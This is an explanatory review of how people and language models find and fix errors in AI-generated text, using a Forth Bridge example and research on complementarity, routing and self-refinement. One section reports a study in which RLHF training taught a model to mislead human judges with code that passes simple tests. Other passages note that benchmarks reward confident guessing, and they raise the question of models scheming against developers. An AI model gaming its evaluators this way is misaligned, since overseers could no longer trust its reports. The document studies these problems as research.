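# Correcting AI-generated text: when people and models together do better than either alone

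## The steps of correcting generated text, and who can do them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including reports, summaries and computer code. Much of this text is usable as it stands, but some contains false statements, code that fails or sentences a careful editor would cut. Correcting a draft, meaning the uncorrected text, takes four steps: finding a possible fault, checking that it is one, rewriting the passage and accepting the change. A person can do all four without AI help (human-only correction), a model can do them alone (model-only), or the two can share the work (combined).

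### How a draft comes about, and what goes wrong in it

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. In this stage, called pretraining, the model learns which words are likely to follow others. A second stage, post-training, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. The model writes by adding one likely piece of text after another. It may also search the web or run code, but it still picks its words by likelihood, so what it writes can be false.

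In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and a model cannot tell them apart where the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should invent an answer for at least a fifth of them. The result applies to models that imitate their training text well; a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors but would be useless. Post-training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a developer who tunes a model to the tests rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues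 asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025, for the first author's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. A related error is a claim that the draft's own source does not support. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in long AI-written research reports by the stage at which they arise. Some arise in collecting sources (a made-up reference), some in analysis (cause and effect reversed, two findings merged into one) and some in generalising, when dropping a qualifier turns a narrow result into a broad one. Longer answers contain more factual errors, which *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned.

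*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies, which most often reported functional bugs (the program does the wrong thing) and stability bugs (it is unreliable, slow or hard to maintain). In one example, a short function should report whether the keys of a dictionary are all lower-case or all upper-case. The generated version crashes when a key is a number, because it applies the lower-case test to that key, but the fault does not show when all the keys are words.

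Weak prose is harder to pin down than any of these, since no source or test settles whether a sentence is clumsy.

### One draft, taken through the steps

Suppose that a model, asked for a few lines on a Scottish railway bridge, produces this draft:

> The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and carries the railway across the Firth of Forth, near Edinburgh. Thomas Bouch designed it. It is about two and a half kilometres in length, and with regard to its span it was at the time of its opening the one having the longest in the world.

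The second sentence is false: John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the bridge. The third is true and badly written.

**Finding.** A human reader will probably stop at the third sentence and pass over the second, which is short, plain and confident. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated answers from GPT-3.5 from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). True answers averaged 3.98 and blatant fabrications 2.56. Subtle fabrications averaged 3.29, on the accurate side of the midpoint, and a general warning about possible inaccuracies lowered that only to 3.13.

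A model can check a draft claim by claim without getting bored, but it also marks things that are fine. The bridge is 2,467 metres long, and a model given that figure may well report "two and a half kilometres" as an error. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which compared people and models marking faults in text, found that models did flag rounded values this way. Only 49.5% of a sample of the models' marks were fully correct. The figure for a smaller sample of crowdworkers' marks was 45.3%, so the crowdworkers were not a reliable standard for judging the models.

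An editor can merge the human and model lists of suspected faults, or read the draft with the model's list alongside. Merging helps because checkers miss different things. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of summaries that misstate the story they summarise, two faulty summaries were found only by ordinary annotators, four only by experts and six only by a third, hybrid method. A fault that everyone misses at this step stays in the text, because later steps cover only marked sentences. A false alarm takes time to check.

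**Checking.** Wang, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, divided factual correction into eight tasks, six of which come before any editing. The checker splits the draft into single claims, makes each claim stand alone ("Thomas Bouch designed the Forth Bridge"), picks the claims worth checking, gathers evidence, judges whether the evidence supports or refutes each claim, and decides whether the claim needs correcting. Bouch did design a bridge for this crossing, but its backers dropped the plan after his Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879. A search for the two names together therefore returns many pages, and a hasty checker, human or model, could mistake one of them for support.

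Careful checking is slow. Without software, Wang and colleagues' annotators took about an hour and a half to check a 120-word answer and more than four hours to check a 400-word one. With a tool that split the text into claims and fetched evidence automatically, checking a text of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes. People still judged the claims, and for 222 of 661 the fetched evidence was not enough to decide, so they had to search for more themselves. An organisation with thousands of drafts may not have time for even this, and may send only the doubtful cases to a person. This is called routing, and it is usually based on the model's stated confidence.

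A checker who wrongly approves the sentence about Bouch leaves the error in the text, where it now counts as checked, and one who wrongly flags a true sentence passes it on to be changed for the worse.

**Rewriting.** The factual repair is small and only replaces "Thomas Bouch" with "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker". Wang and colleagues allow a false claim to be deleted, or part of it to be deleted or replaced, and require the result to keep the original intent and style. The clumsy sentence needs more revision. *Automatic and Human-AI Interactive Text Generation* (Dou, Laban and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of revision as improving a text by some criterion, such as readability, while largely keeping its meaning and length. A good version would be "About two and a half kilometres long, it had the longest span in the world when it opened." "It was the longest bridge in the world when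 it opened" reads even better but is false, because the rebuilt Tay Bridge was longer.

Translators call a person's revision of machine-produced text post-editing, while a model's revision of a draft with no person involved is usually called refinement. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage models do while editing. They gave each model an instruction and then its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by category and then merging the files again, and compared the result with the original. After 20 such edits, the three strongest models they tested had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Python code was an exception, which 17 of 19 models returned intact. The tests used early 2026 models and heavy reorganisations of whole documents, so the 25% figure is weak evidence about small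 edits such as replacing one name with another, but it does show that an edit needs checking as much as the draft did.

**Accepting.** Someone now compares the old passage with the new one and decides which to keep. An editor who rejects the Fowler and Baker correction, perhaps because Bouch's name is familiar, keeps an error that had already been found. An editor who accepts "the longest bridge in the world" adds an error that the draft did not have. Following a model when it is wrong is known as over-reliance. In a model-only arrangement, a program may accept the change by rule. This can work tolerably well for code, because the program can run a set of tests first, but there is no comparable check for a paragraph about a bridge.

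### What the studies measure

Studies of fault-finding usually treat it as a yes-or-no question about each passage, as *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) does, and report recall and precision. Recall is the share of real faults that the checker caught. Precision is the share of the checker's marks that were real faults, so low precision means many false alarms. If a report has 100 statements, 10 of them false, and a checker marks 12 statements, 6 of them correctly, recall is 60% and precision is 50%. Accuracy, the share of all statements that the checker judged correctly, is 90%. A checker who marked nothing would also score 90%, so accuracy alone is not very informative when faults are rare.

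Recall alone can mislead too. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source software, each with one known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, though that share reflects how the researchers chose the cases. The best AI reviewer named 71.9% of all the bugs in its first five comments, and the human and AI reviewers together found 82.1%. The researchers got the last figure by combining separate results, so it doesn't show complementarity, which means that people and AI working together do better than the better of the two alone. Not all of the code was machine-written, and the researchers did not count how many of the AI reviewer's other comments were false alarms.

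Researchers often measure the quality of a finished text by blind preference, in which a judge picks the better of two versions without knowing who or what produced them. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work by models with work by people in their own occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect, since OpenAI's models favoured em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person. Judges also weigh everything together, including layout, so they can prefer a version that names the wrong engineer.

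Time is the remaining measure, and it means little on its own. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts given the same machine-written brief, which would take 90 minutes to produce by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, approves it and sends it out after six minutes with both errors still in it. Lijo therefore wants every claim of time saved to come with a count of the errors let through. Checking also limits how much time can be saved. Using GDPval's figures, Lijo calculates that an expert who reviews every GPT-5 draft can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one who does the task unaided.

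### Why training and oversight depend on it

Developers use people's judgements of drafts to train models as well as to test them, for example in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides RLHF into two parts. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. In the second, further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training doesn't penalize faults that people overlook, so it can lead a model to produce faults that are harder to notice.

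Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this happening under ordinary training. Human judges in a pilot had tested programs with a few simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Judges, given ten minutes per program, approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the model was trained. The share of correct programs barely rose, and the judges' rate of wrong verdicts went from 31.3% to 45.7%. (The study's "false positives" are missed faults, meaning wrong answers that a judge approved.) The models were small and are now old, and judges with more time might have done better, but the effect requires only that a judge miss some faults.

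Judges miss more errors when the output is long and difficult. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) skimmed or matched keywords, and tended to fill the gaps in fluent answers themselves. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check research reports on questions from their own fields. The reports included planted claims whose correctness was already known, and four in five of these contained an error. On their own, the specialists judged 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. Models then challenged their verdicts with evidence, and the specialists ruled on each dispute. After four rounds, accuracy was 90.9%, though some of that gain may come from checking the claims again rather than from the models.

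A model can do the judging instead. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a model with fact-checking tools matched the reference labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did, possibly because people tire and work under time pressure. But models also have trouble with size. In Yang and colleagues' data, AI reviewers were less likely to catch bugs in larger changes.

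Plans for supervising more capable systems often split a task that is too hard to judge into smaller ones and give each to a person. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that these plans assume a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. For example, someone might have to judge how much an experiment reveals about whether a new model is scheming against its developers. A wrong answer could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment.

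## When a combination can beat both the person and the model

A specialist who cannot judge an experiment alone may well be able to with a model's help. But this doesn't necessarily mean the two should work together, because the model might have done even better alone.

### Two standards of success

A combination shows complementarity if it does better than both the person alone and the model alone. Augmentation is a weaker standard, which requires only that the combination do better than the person alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call complementarity "synergy". Suppose an editor finds 60% of the errors in a set of drafts, a model finds 80%, and the editor using the model's list finds 75%. This is augmentation without complementarity, and a publisher who cared only about the number of errors found would do better to use the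 model alone.

Augmentation is easy to achieve with a good model. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a review of the research, points out that in many of the studies that achieved it, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so they could have improved by accepting every suggestion. Copying the model cannot produce complementarity, because it only matches the model's score. Augmentation is still a sensible standard where law or ethics requires a person to decide, because the model can't be used alone.

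### Opportunity, risk and the perfect chooser

Suppose that an editor and a model each judge whether the same 100 statements in a draft are true, and that neither sees the other's answers. They might do as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Editor right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Editor wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The model is right on 80 statements and the editor on 70. The 10 statements that only the editor judged correctly are what *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the opportunity, because the editor's answer would correct the model's error. The 20 that only the model judged correctly are the risk, because the editor's answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

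A perfect chooser would pick the right answer whenever either the editor or the model has given it. It would score 60 + 20 + 10 = 90, which is 10 more than the model. In general, the perfect chooser's score equals the model's score plus the opportunity, and it also equals the person's score plus the risk. It therefore beats the better of the two by the opportunity or the risk, whichever is smaller. If the editor is right only where the model is also right, the opportunity is zero and no method of choosing between their answers can beat the model. In practice, there is often some room to improve on both. On 3,957 safety-related judgements, Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5%.

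In practice, the person choosing doesn't know who is right. Suppose the editor has the last word and overrules the model on some of the 30 statements where they disagree, correcting 6 of its errors and introducing 8 new ones. The result is 80 + 6 − 8 = 78, which is better than the editor's 70 but worse than the model's 80. The editor took the right side in 18 of the 30 disagreements, but always siding with the model would have been right in 20. To achieve complementarity here, the editor has to take the right side in more than two thirds of the disagreements.

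Yang and colleagues' combined total for human and AI code reviewers was in effect a perfect chooser's score.

A team can do even better than a perfect chooser, however, because two parties who exchange information can reach an answer that neither had alone. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example with 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15, including 5 that both get wrong. Choosing perfectly between their answers would fix 8 of the AI's 13 errors, but the other 5 need a new answer. The team ends with 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI alone. It adopts 3 of the person's correct answers and solves 3 of the cases both had got wrong, but it also gets 2 wrong that the AI alone had right.

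New answers matter more in rewriting than in true-or-false judgements because a faulty sentence can be rewritten in many ways. An editor may be sure that Thomas Bouch did not design the Forth Bridge without knowing who did, while a model that missed the error may give the right names when asked. Hemmer and colleagues trace such gains to two sources. The person and the AI may have different information, as in the researchers' house-price experiment, where only the person saw a photograph of the house, or they may be able to do different things with the same information.

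### What routing can gain

In the arrangements above, both members judge every case. With routing, the score can change only on the cases sent to the person, so the gain is easy to calculate:

> gain over the model = share of cases routed × (person's accuracy − model's accuracy, both on the routed cases)

Suppose the model alone scores 80 on 100 statements, and a router sends 20 of them to the editor. On those 20, the editor is right 10 times (50%) and the model would have been right 12 times (60%). The gain is 0.2 × (50 − 60) = −2 points, so the system scores 78. A better router might pick 20 statements on which the same editor is right 13 times (65%) and the model would have been right only 8 times (40%). The gain is then 0.2 × (65 − 40) = 5 points, and the system scores 85.

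The formula uses the editor's accuracy on the routed statements, not their overall accuracy. An editor who is right on only half of those statements still helps if the model would have been right on a third of them. Even an excellent editor is no use on statements that the model already gets right. Vaccaro and colleagues summarise an image-labelling experiment in which the model labelled an image itself when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and passed the other images to people. People alone were right on 67% of the images, the model alone on 75%, and the routed system on 84%. If the system had sent a third of the images to people, they would have had to be 27 points more accurate than the model on that third, despite being 8 points less accurate overall.

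### Why different errors matter more than equal skill

Overall skill is a poor guide to opportunity, which depends on which cases each member gets wrong. Suppose a model and an editor are each right on 80 of 100 statements, and 15 of their 20 errors are on the same statements. The editor can correct only 5 of the model's errors. A weaker editor, who is right on 60 statements and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, could correct about 12. The weaker editor also brings more risk, being wrong on about 32 statements the model got right, compared with 5 for the stronger editor, so a careless choice between the two answers would do more harm.

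Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this overlap with photographs. They blurred 1,200 pictures of animals, vehicles and household objects to four degrees, and had 145 people and five image-recognition programs say what each showed. They then estimated the correlation between two judges' confidence in an answer, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two programs, but only about 0.4 between a person and a program.

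Steyvers and colleagues combined two judges' answers with a formula that weighs each answer by the confidence behind it. Their test for complementarity, unlike the one used here, required a person paired with a program to beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs. Mixed pairs often passed, sometimes with a program that was less accurate than the person, but only when the two were fairly close in accuracy. The researchers calculated that a correlation of zero would allow a wider gap, though not an unlimited one. Pairing judges who make different errors can therefore improve accuracy, but a large difference in skill can prevent the gain.

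Confidence ratings help in choosing between the person's answer and the model's. On the most heavily blurred pictures, pairs of one person and one model were right 63.6% of the time when the formula for combining their answers ignored confidence, and 72.2% when it used both members' ratings. The people had rated their confidence only as low, medium or high.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found something similar with text. The task, which resembles the checking step of correction, was to pick the original from two versions of a published abstract, one of which GPT-4 had altered to report a different result. Three versions of Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, were slightly more accurate than neuroscientists. Adding the human judgements still improved every team of models, and a model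 gained more from a human partner than from another model. When the researchers combined the judgements without weighting them by confidence, teams with a human no longer reliably did better.

Yáñez and colleagues chose these test cases and models partly because the gap between people and models was small, and they warn that a person may have nothing to add to a far better model. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, a theoretical paper from 2021, gives another reason to expect this. It argues that as models learn from more of the information people use, their predictions become more accurate and more like people's, so the person's prediction should get less weight. The likely exception is unusual cases, in which past data mislead.

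Evidence from newer models is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, against 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini, so a person still added more new information than another model did. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the errors of people and language models overlap, quite strongly on one of its two sets of questions. The researchers tried to make the models err differently, for instance by prompting them to argue against the human forecast or to rely on other information. Only one of these prompts helped, and only slightly, on one set of questions.

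### An early success

One of the first experiments to compare people alone, a language model alone, and the two together found a clear case of complementarity. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers from a model that knew more than they did but was often wrong. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from school and professional exams or about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to look through. They could question a 52-billion-parameter chatbot in any way they liked.

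On the exam questions, people averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the chatbot, which scored 65.6% at best on its own. On the story questions, they averaged 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the chatbot, which scored 66.9% at best on its own. The transcripts show that participants did better than either alone by learning to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up.

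The experiment was small, with five participants and 100 questions per condition for each task. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each group because these two already outperformed the model unaided, scoring 84% and 89%. That suited the study's purpose, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. People correcting real drafts don't have that advantage. Even so, the participants were overconfident. On the exam questions, the answers that the group rated as 99% certain were right 81% of the time.

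The result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that people and a 2022 language model could do better together than either did alone. That model was only moderately better than its users and made errors they could learn to recognise. Current models are much stronger, and the participants answered questions rather than revising text.

### What experiments show on average

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that a model's advice cannot make a person do worse if they weigh it perfectly, allowing for what they already know, so any loss must come from how people use the advice.

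Combinations often do worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106, which yielded 370 effect sizes because some experiments had several conditions or measures. To put accuracy, error and quality ratings on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination averaged 2.3 points less than whatever it was compared with. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

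| Comparison | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the person alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better member | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in tasks of deciding | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in tasks of creating | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … where the person was better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| … where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

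The combinations thus showed augmentation, but on average they fell short of complementarity by a small but statistically significant amount. The results varied widely. Of 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks, 140 favoured the combination over its better member. The 96 effect sizes for text tasks averaged −0.17, with an interval that included zero.

**Creating and deciding.** The average effect for creating tasks, which have an open answer such as a summary or a picture, is 0.19. It rests on only 34 effect sizes and is not a significant gain, because the interval runs from a slight loss to a medium-sized gain. The difference between creating and deciding tasks is significant. The university's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), goes further and describes combinations in creative tasks as "often better" than either member, giving the summarising of social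 media posts as an example. The paper's supplement describes one experiment on summarising posts, and in it the combination did not beat people working alone. A model drafted the summaries and people edited them, which is close to the rewriting step of correction. On a seven-point scale, the edited drafts scored 5.5, against 4.7 for the model's own summaries and 5.8 for those that people wrote from scratch.

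A combination seems more likely to beat both the person and the AI when the person is the better of the two. In one study, two tasks used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Thomas Malone, one of the paper's authors, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Someone who mostly keeps their own answers already roughly matches the better of the two if they are more accurate than the AI, but if they are less accurate, they have to defer to it often just to catch up.

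The analysis covers simple statistical models, deep-learning systems and simulated systems whose advice the researchers chose. Because the search ended in June 2023, few of the systems were language models like those people now use to write drafts. The loss was concentrated in the simple models (g = −0.59), while the average for deep-learning systems was close to zero (−0.02). That might have been a reason to expect better results from generative AI.

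### Later results with generative AI

So far, the results for generative AI are no better. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the figures. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to −0.20.

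The estimate of the loss rests on much less evidence than the estimate of the gain. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and these provided 171 effect sizes. Most research on working with generative AI therefore cannot show whether the person was needed. Peer review also takes time, so the newest models are probably underrepresented. The automation adds some uncertainty, since the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. However, a second agent rechecked the figures from another 30 and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

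Combinations compared more favourably with both the person alone and the better of the two in experiments where the person and the AI did different parts of the task. This fits the arithmetic of routing, but the researchers tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments with a fixed division of labour. One was the image-labelling system that reached 84%, and another was the summary-editing task in which people did better on their own.

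These averages weight every error equally, or as the original experiment did. A reviewer of an early version of the 2024 paper objected, in comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare, serious failures, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and proposed measures that account for how much harm each kind of error does. With such a measure, the editor who scored 78 might come out ahead of the model, for example if the 6 rescued statements were libellous and the 8 spoiled ones concerned the length of a bridge.

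## Correction by a model alone

The editor in the earlier example scored 78 at judging statements with a model's help, while the model alone scored 80. A model that corrects a draft alone must also rewrite the faulty statements, leave the sound ones as they are and stop at a sensible point. A person and a model together have to do better than the model does alone on all this work.

### The loop

Usually, a program asks one model for a draft, then sends the draft back and asks what is wrong with it. The model's reply is called a critique. The program then sends the model both the draft and the critique and asks for a corrected version. It repeats the critique and correction steps until a stop rule ends the loop. Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, works this way and needs no extra training. In a simpler variant, the program skips the critique and just asks the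 model to improve the text.

The program may stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the model reports that nothing is left to fix, when the draft passes an outside check such as a set of tests, or when the text has nearly stopped changing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, studied this last rule by having GPT-5.5 edit 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They counted an abstract as settled when two edits in a row each changed less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of the word count. On average that took 2.4 edits at the model's default setting and 1.4 with random variation switched off, so most of the later rounds achieved little. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judge for ten of the abstracts, picked the tenth version as the best every time and found no change of meaning. But a settled text can still be wrong, because an error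 the model misses in the first round may well survive all ten.

### Checking with no new information

Madaan and colleagues reported that models improved their own work on a range of tasks. Jie Huang and colleagues soon disputed this for reasoning problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. On test sets such as GSM8K, a collection of school math questions, they found that revision often failed to improve the answers unless the model got good outside feedback. Both findings can be true, since a model may be able to improve its prose but still miss its own arithmetic mistakes.

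Simple arithmetic shows why revision can fail even when a model does repair some errors:

> gain = share of statements wrong × rate of repair − share right × rate of spoiling

The more accurate a draft is, the smaller the share of correct statements a model can spoil before its revision does more harm than good. Suppose the model repairs a quarter of the wrong statements. If 80 of 100 statements are right, it repairs 5, and spoiling 5 of the 80 right ones, or about 6%, cancels the gain. If 96 are right, it repairs only one, and spoiling about 1% of the right ones cancels the gain.

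*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems, from mathematics to California bar exam essays. Each problem had a checklist of about ten points, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. The models could revise each answer up to four times. Without feedback, the pass rate of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, and GPT-5's rose from 27.5% to 29.1%. Across all the models, the change ranged from a loss of 2.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.6. Most models stopped revising around the third or fourth version, with most of the problems still unsolved.

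DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason at length before answering, did particularly badly. In its second revision, 8.1% of results went from wrong to right and 19.1% from right to wrong. While writing its first answer, it had often gone back to check a step or try another approach. In later rounds its reasoning was about 70% shorter and mostly confirmed the answer it already had. Such models may therefore do much of their self-correction before anyone sees a draft, and comparing drafts doesn't measure that part.

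Finding the faults seems to be the weak step. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the marking criteria, without saying how to meet them, it scored 75.8% after four revisions, compared with 31.3% without the criteria. The model could evidently make many of the repairs once it had the criteria.

Stronger models are not necessarily better at correcting themselves. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li found that weaker models repaired a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did. Li's explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper, while a weak model makes more slips that a second look can catch.

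On hard problems, the sceptics of 2023 were still largely right about the models of 2025. There were exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.1's gain of 7.8 points on law questions. The newest models in RefineBench date from the summer of 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

### What outside evidence adds

A model that wrote "Thomas Bouch" because its training made the name likely will probably find the name plausible when it rereads the sentence. Asking again gives it no new information, but a web page about Fowler and Baker does, as does a source document that the draft was supposed to summarise. For code, a failed test can provide new information, because the error message usually points to the faulty line. A critique from a stronger model, or from one trained to write critiques, can supply knowledge that the first model lacks, although the critique may be mistaken.

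In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues told the models after each attempt which checklist points they had missed. Over four revisions, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%, and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 79.0%. This feedback was unusually generous because it came from the same checklist used to mark the answers. In another test, the researchers disclosed only half of the points, and the models dealt well with those but still struggled with the rest.

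Feedback helps a model correct its text only if the model can act on it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this ability by using tasks that a program can check perfectly, such as writing a paragraph of an exact length that contains certain words. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining violation, such as the text being seven words too long. Each of the 19 models had up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with 99.8% of its texts fully correct and Claude Opus 5 with 99.0%, while the weakest model, a small version of Qwen3, got 17.4%. Model size was a poor predictor of success. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 75.8%, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter version.

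Differences in the first drafts don't explain these gaps. When Jiang and colleagues gave the small Llama and three similar models identical drafts, Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often. Unsuccessful models often returned, word for word, to a version that the program had already rejected. The best current models have nearly solved this kind of revision, but counting words is much simpler than deciding whether a web page supports a claim.

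Real evidence is also messier than a perfect error report. Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, compared several sources of evidence on 819 news summaries from a collection whose makers had planted errors, such as "biologists" in place of "astronomers". They used two correction systems, CoVe and RARR, both running on GPT-4o-mini. Each system writes questions about the summary, answers them from the evidence and rewrites the summary to fit the answers. RARR's instructions include six worked examples and CoVe's include none. Another model then scored the results from 0 to 100 for factuality and for overall quality:

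| Evidence | RARR, factuality | RARR, overall | CoVe, factuality | CoVe, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 62 | 65 | 45 | 50 |
| Google result excerpts | 56 | 67 | 50 | 56 |
| Bing result excerpts | 60 | 69 | 46 | 49 |
| Original article | 67 | 75 | 63 | 70 |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs an external search. The overall scores mostly support this, but RARR's factuality score was lower with every search engine than with the model's own knowledge, and higher only with the original article. Search did better on a second measure, the estimated likelihood that the corrected summary contradicts the human-written one. For RARR, this fell from 40% with the model's own knowledge to 35% with Bing excerpts and 19% with the original article.

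The article presumably did best because it contains the fact that each summary got wrong, whereas a search may return pages on the same subject that leave it out. When the systems worked from passages of the full web pages instead of the short excerpts in the search results, RARR's factuality score dropped to about 50, and irrelevant material got into the summaries. So when a draft has a known source, it makes sense to give the model that source.

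### Polishing and repair

Translation shows what a model changes when it revises freely, because each draft has a source text to compare it with. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had nine models translate and revise literary texts in seven language pairs. A model scored the translations from 0 to 100, deducting points for each error according to its severity, so higher is better. In one experiment the researchers crossed a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with a weak one, Qwen2.5-14B:

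| Draft by | Revised by | Draft | After 1 revision | After 3 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 85.7 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | 64.8 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 65.1 | 66.1 |

When the weak model revised the strong model's draft, the score fell by about ten points, most of it in a single pass. When the strong model revised the weak model's draft, the score rose by more than 23 points, ending above the strong model's own first draft but slightly below its own revised draft. The choice of reviser thus mattered more than the choice of drafter. A publisher who uses a cheap model to tidy up an expensive model's text may make the text worse.

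A careful human post-editor would look for doubtful words and leave the rest alone. Tan and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3 did this when it revised its own translations. The model changed about a fifth of some 43,600 words, but showed no preference for words to which it had assigned a low probability when translating. The researchers measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen changed word had a lower probability than a randomly chosen unchanged one. The result was 0.503, where pure chance gives 0.5.

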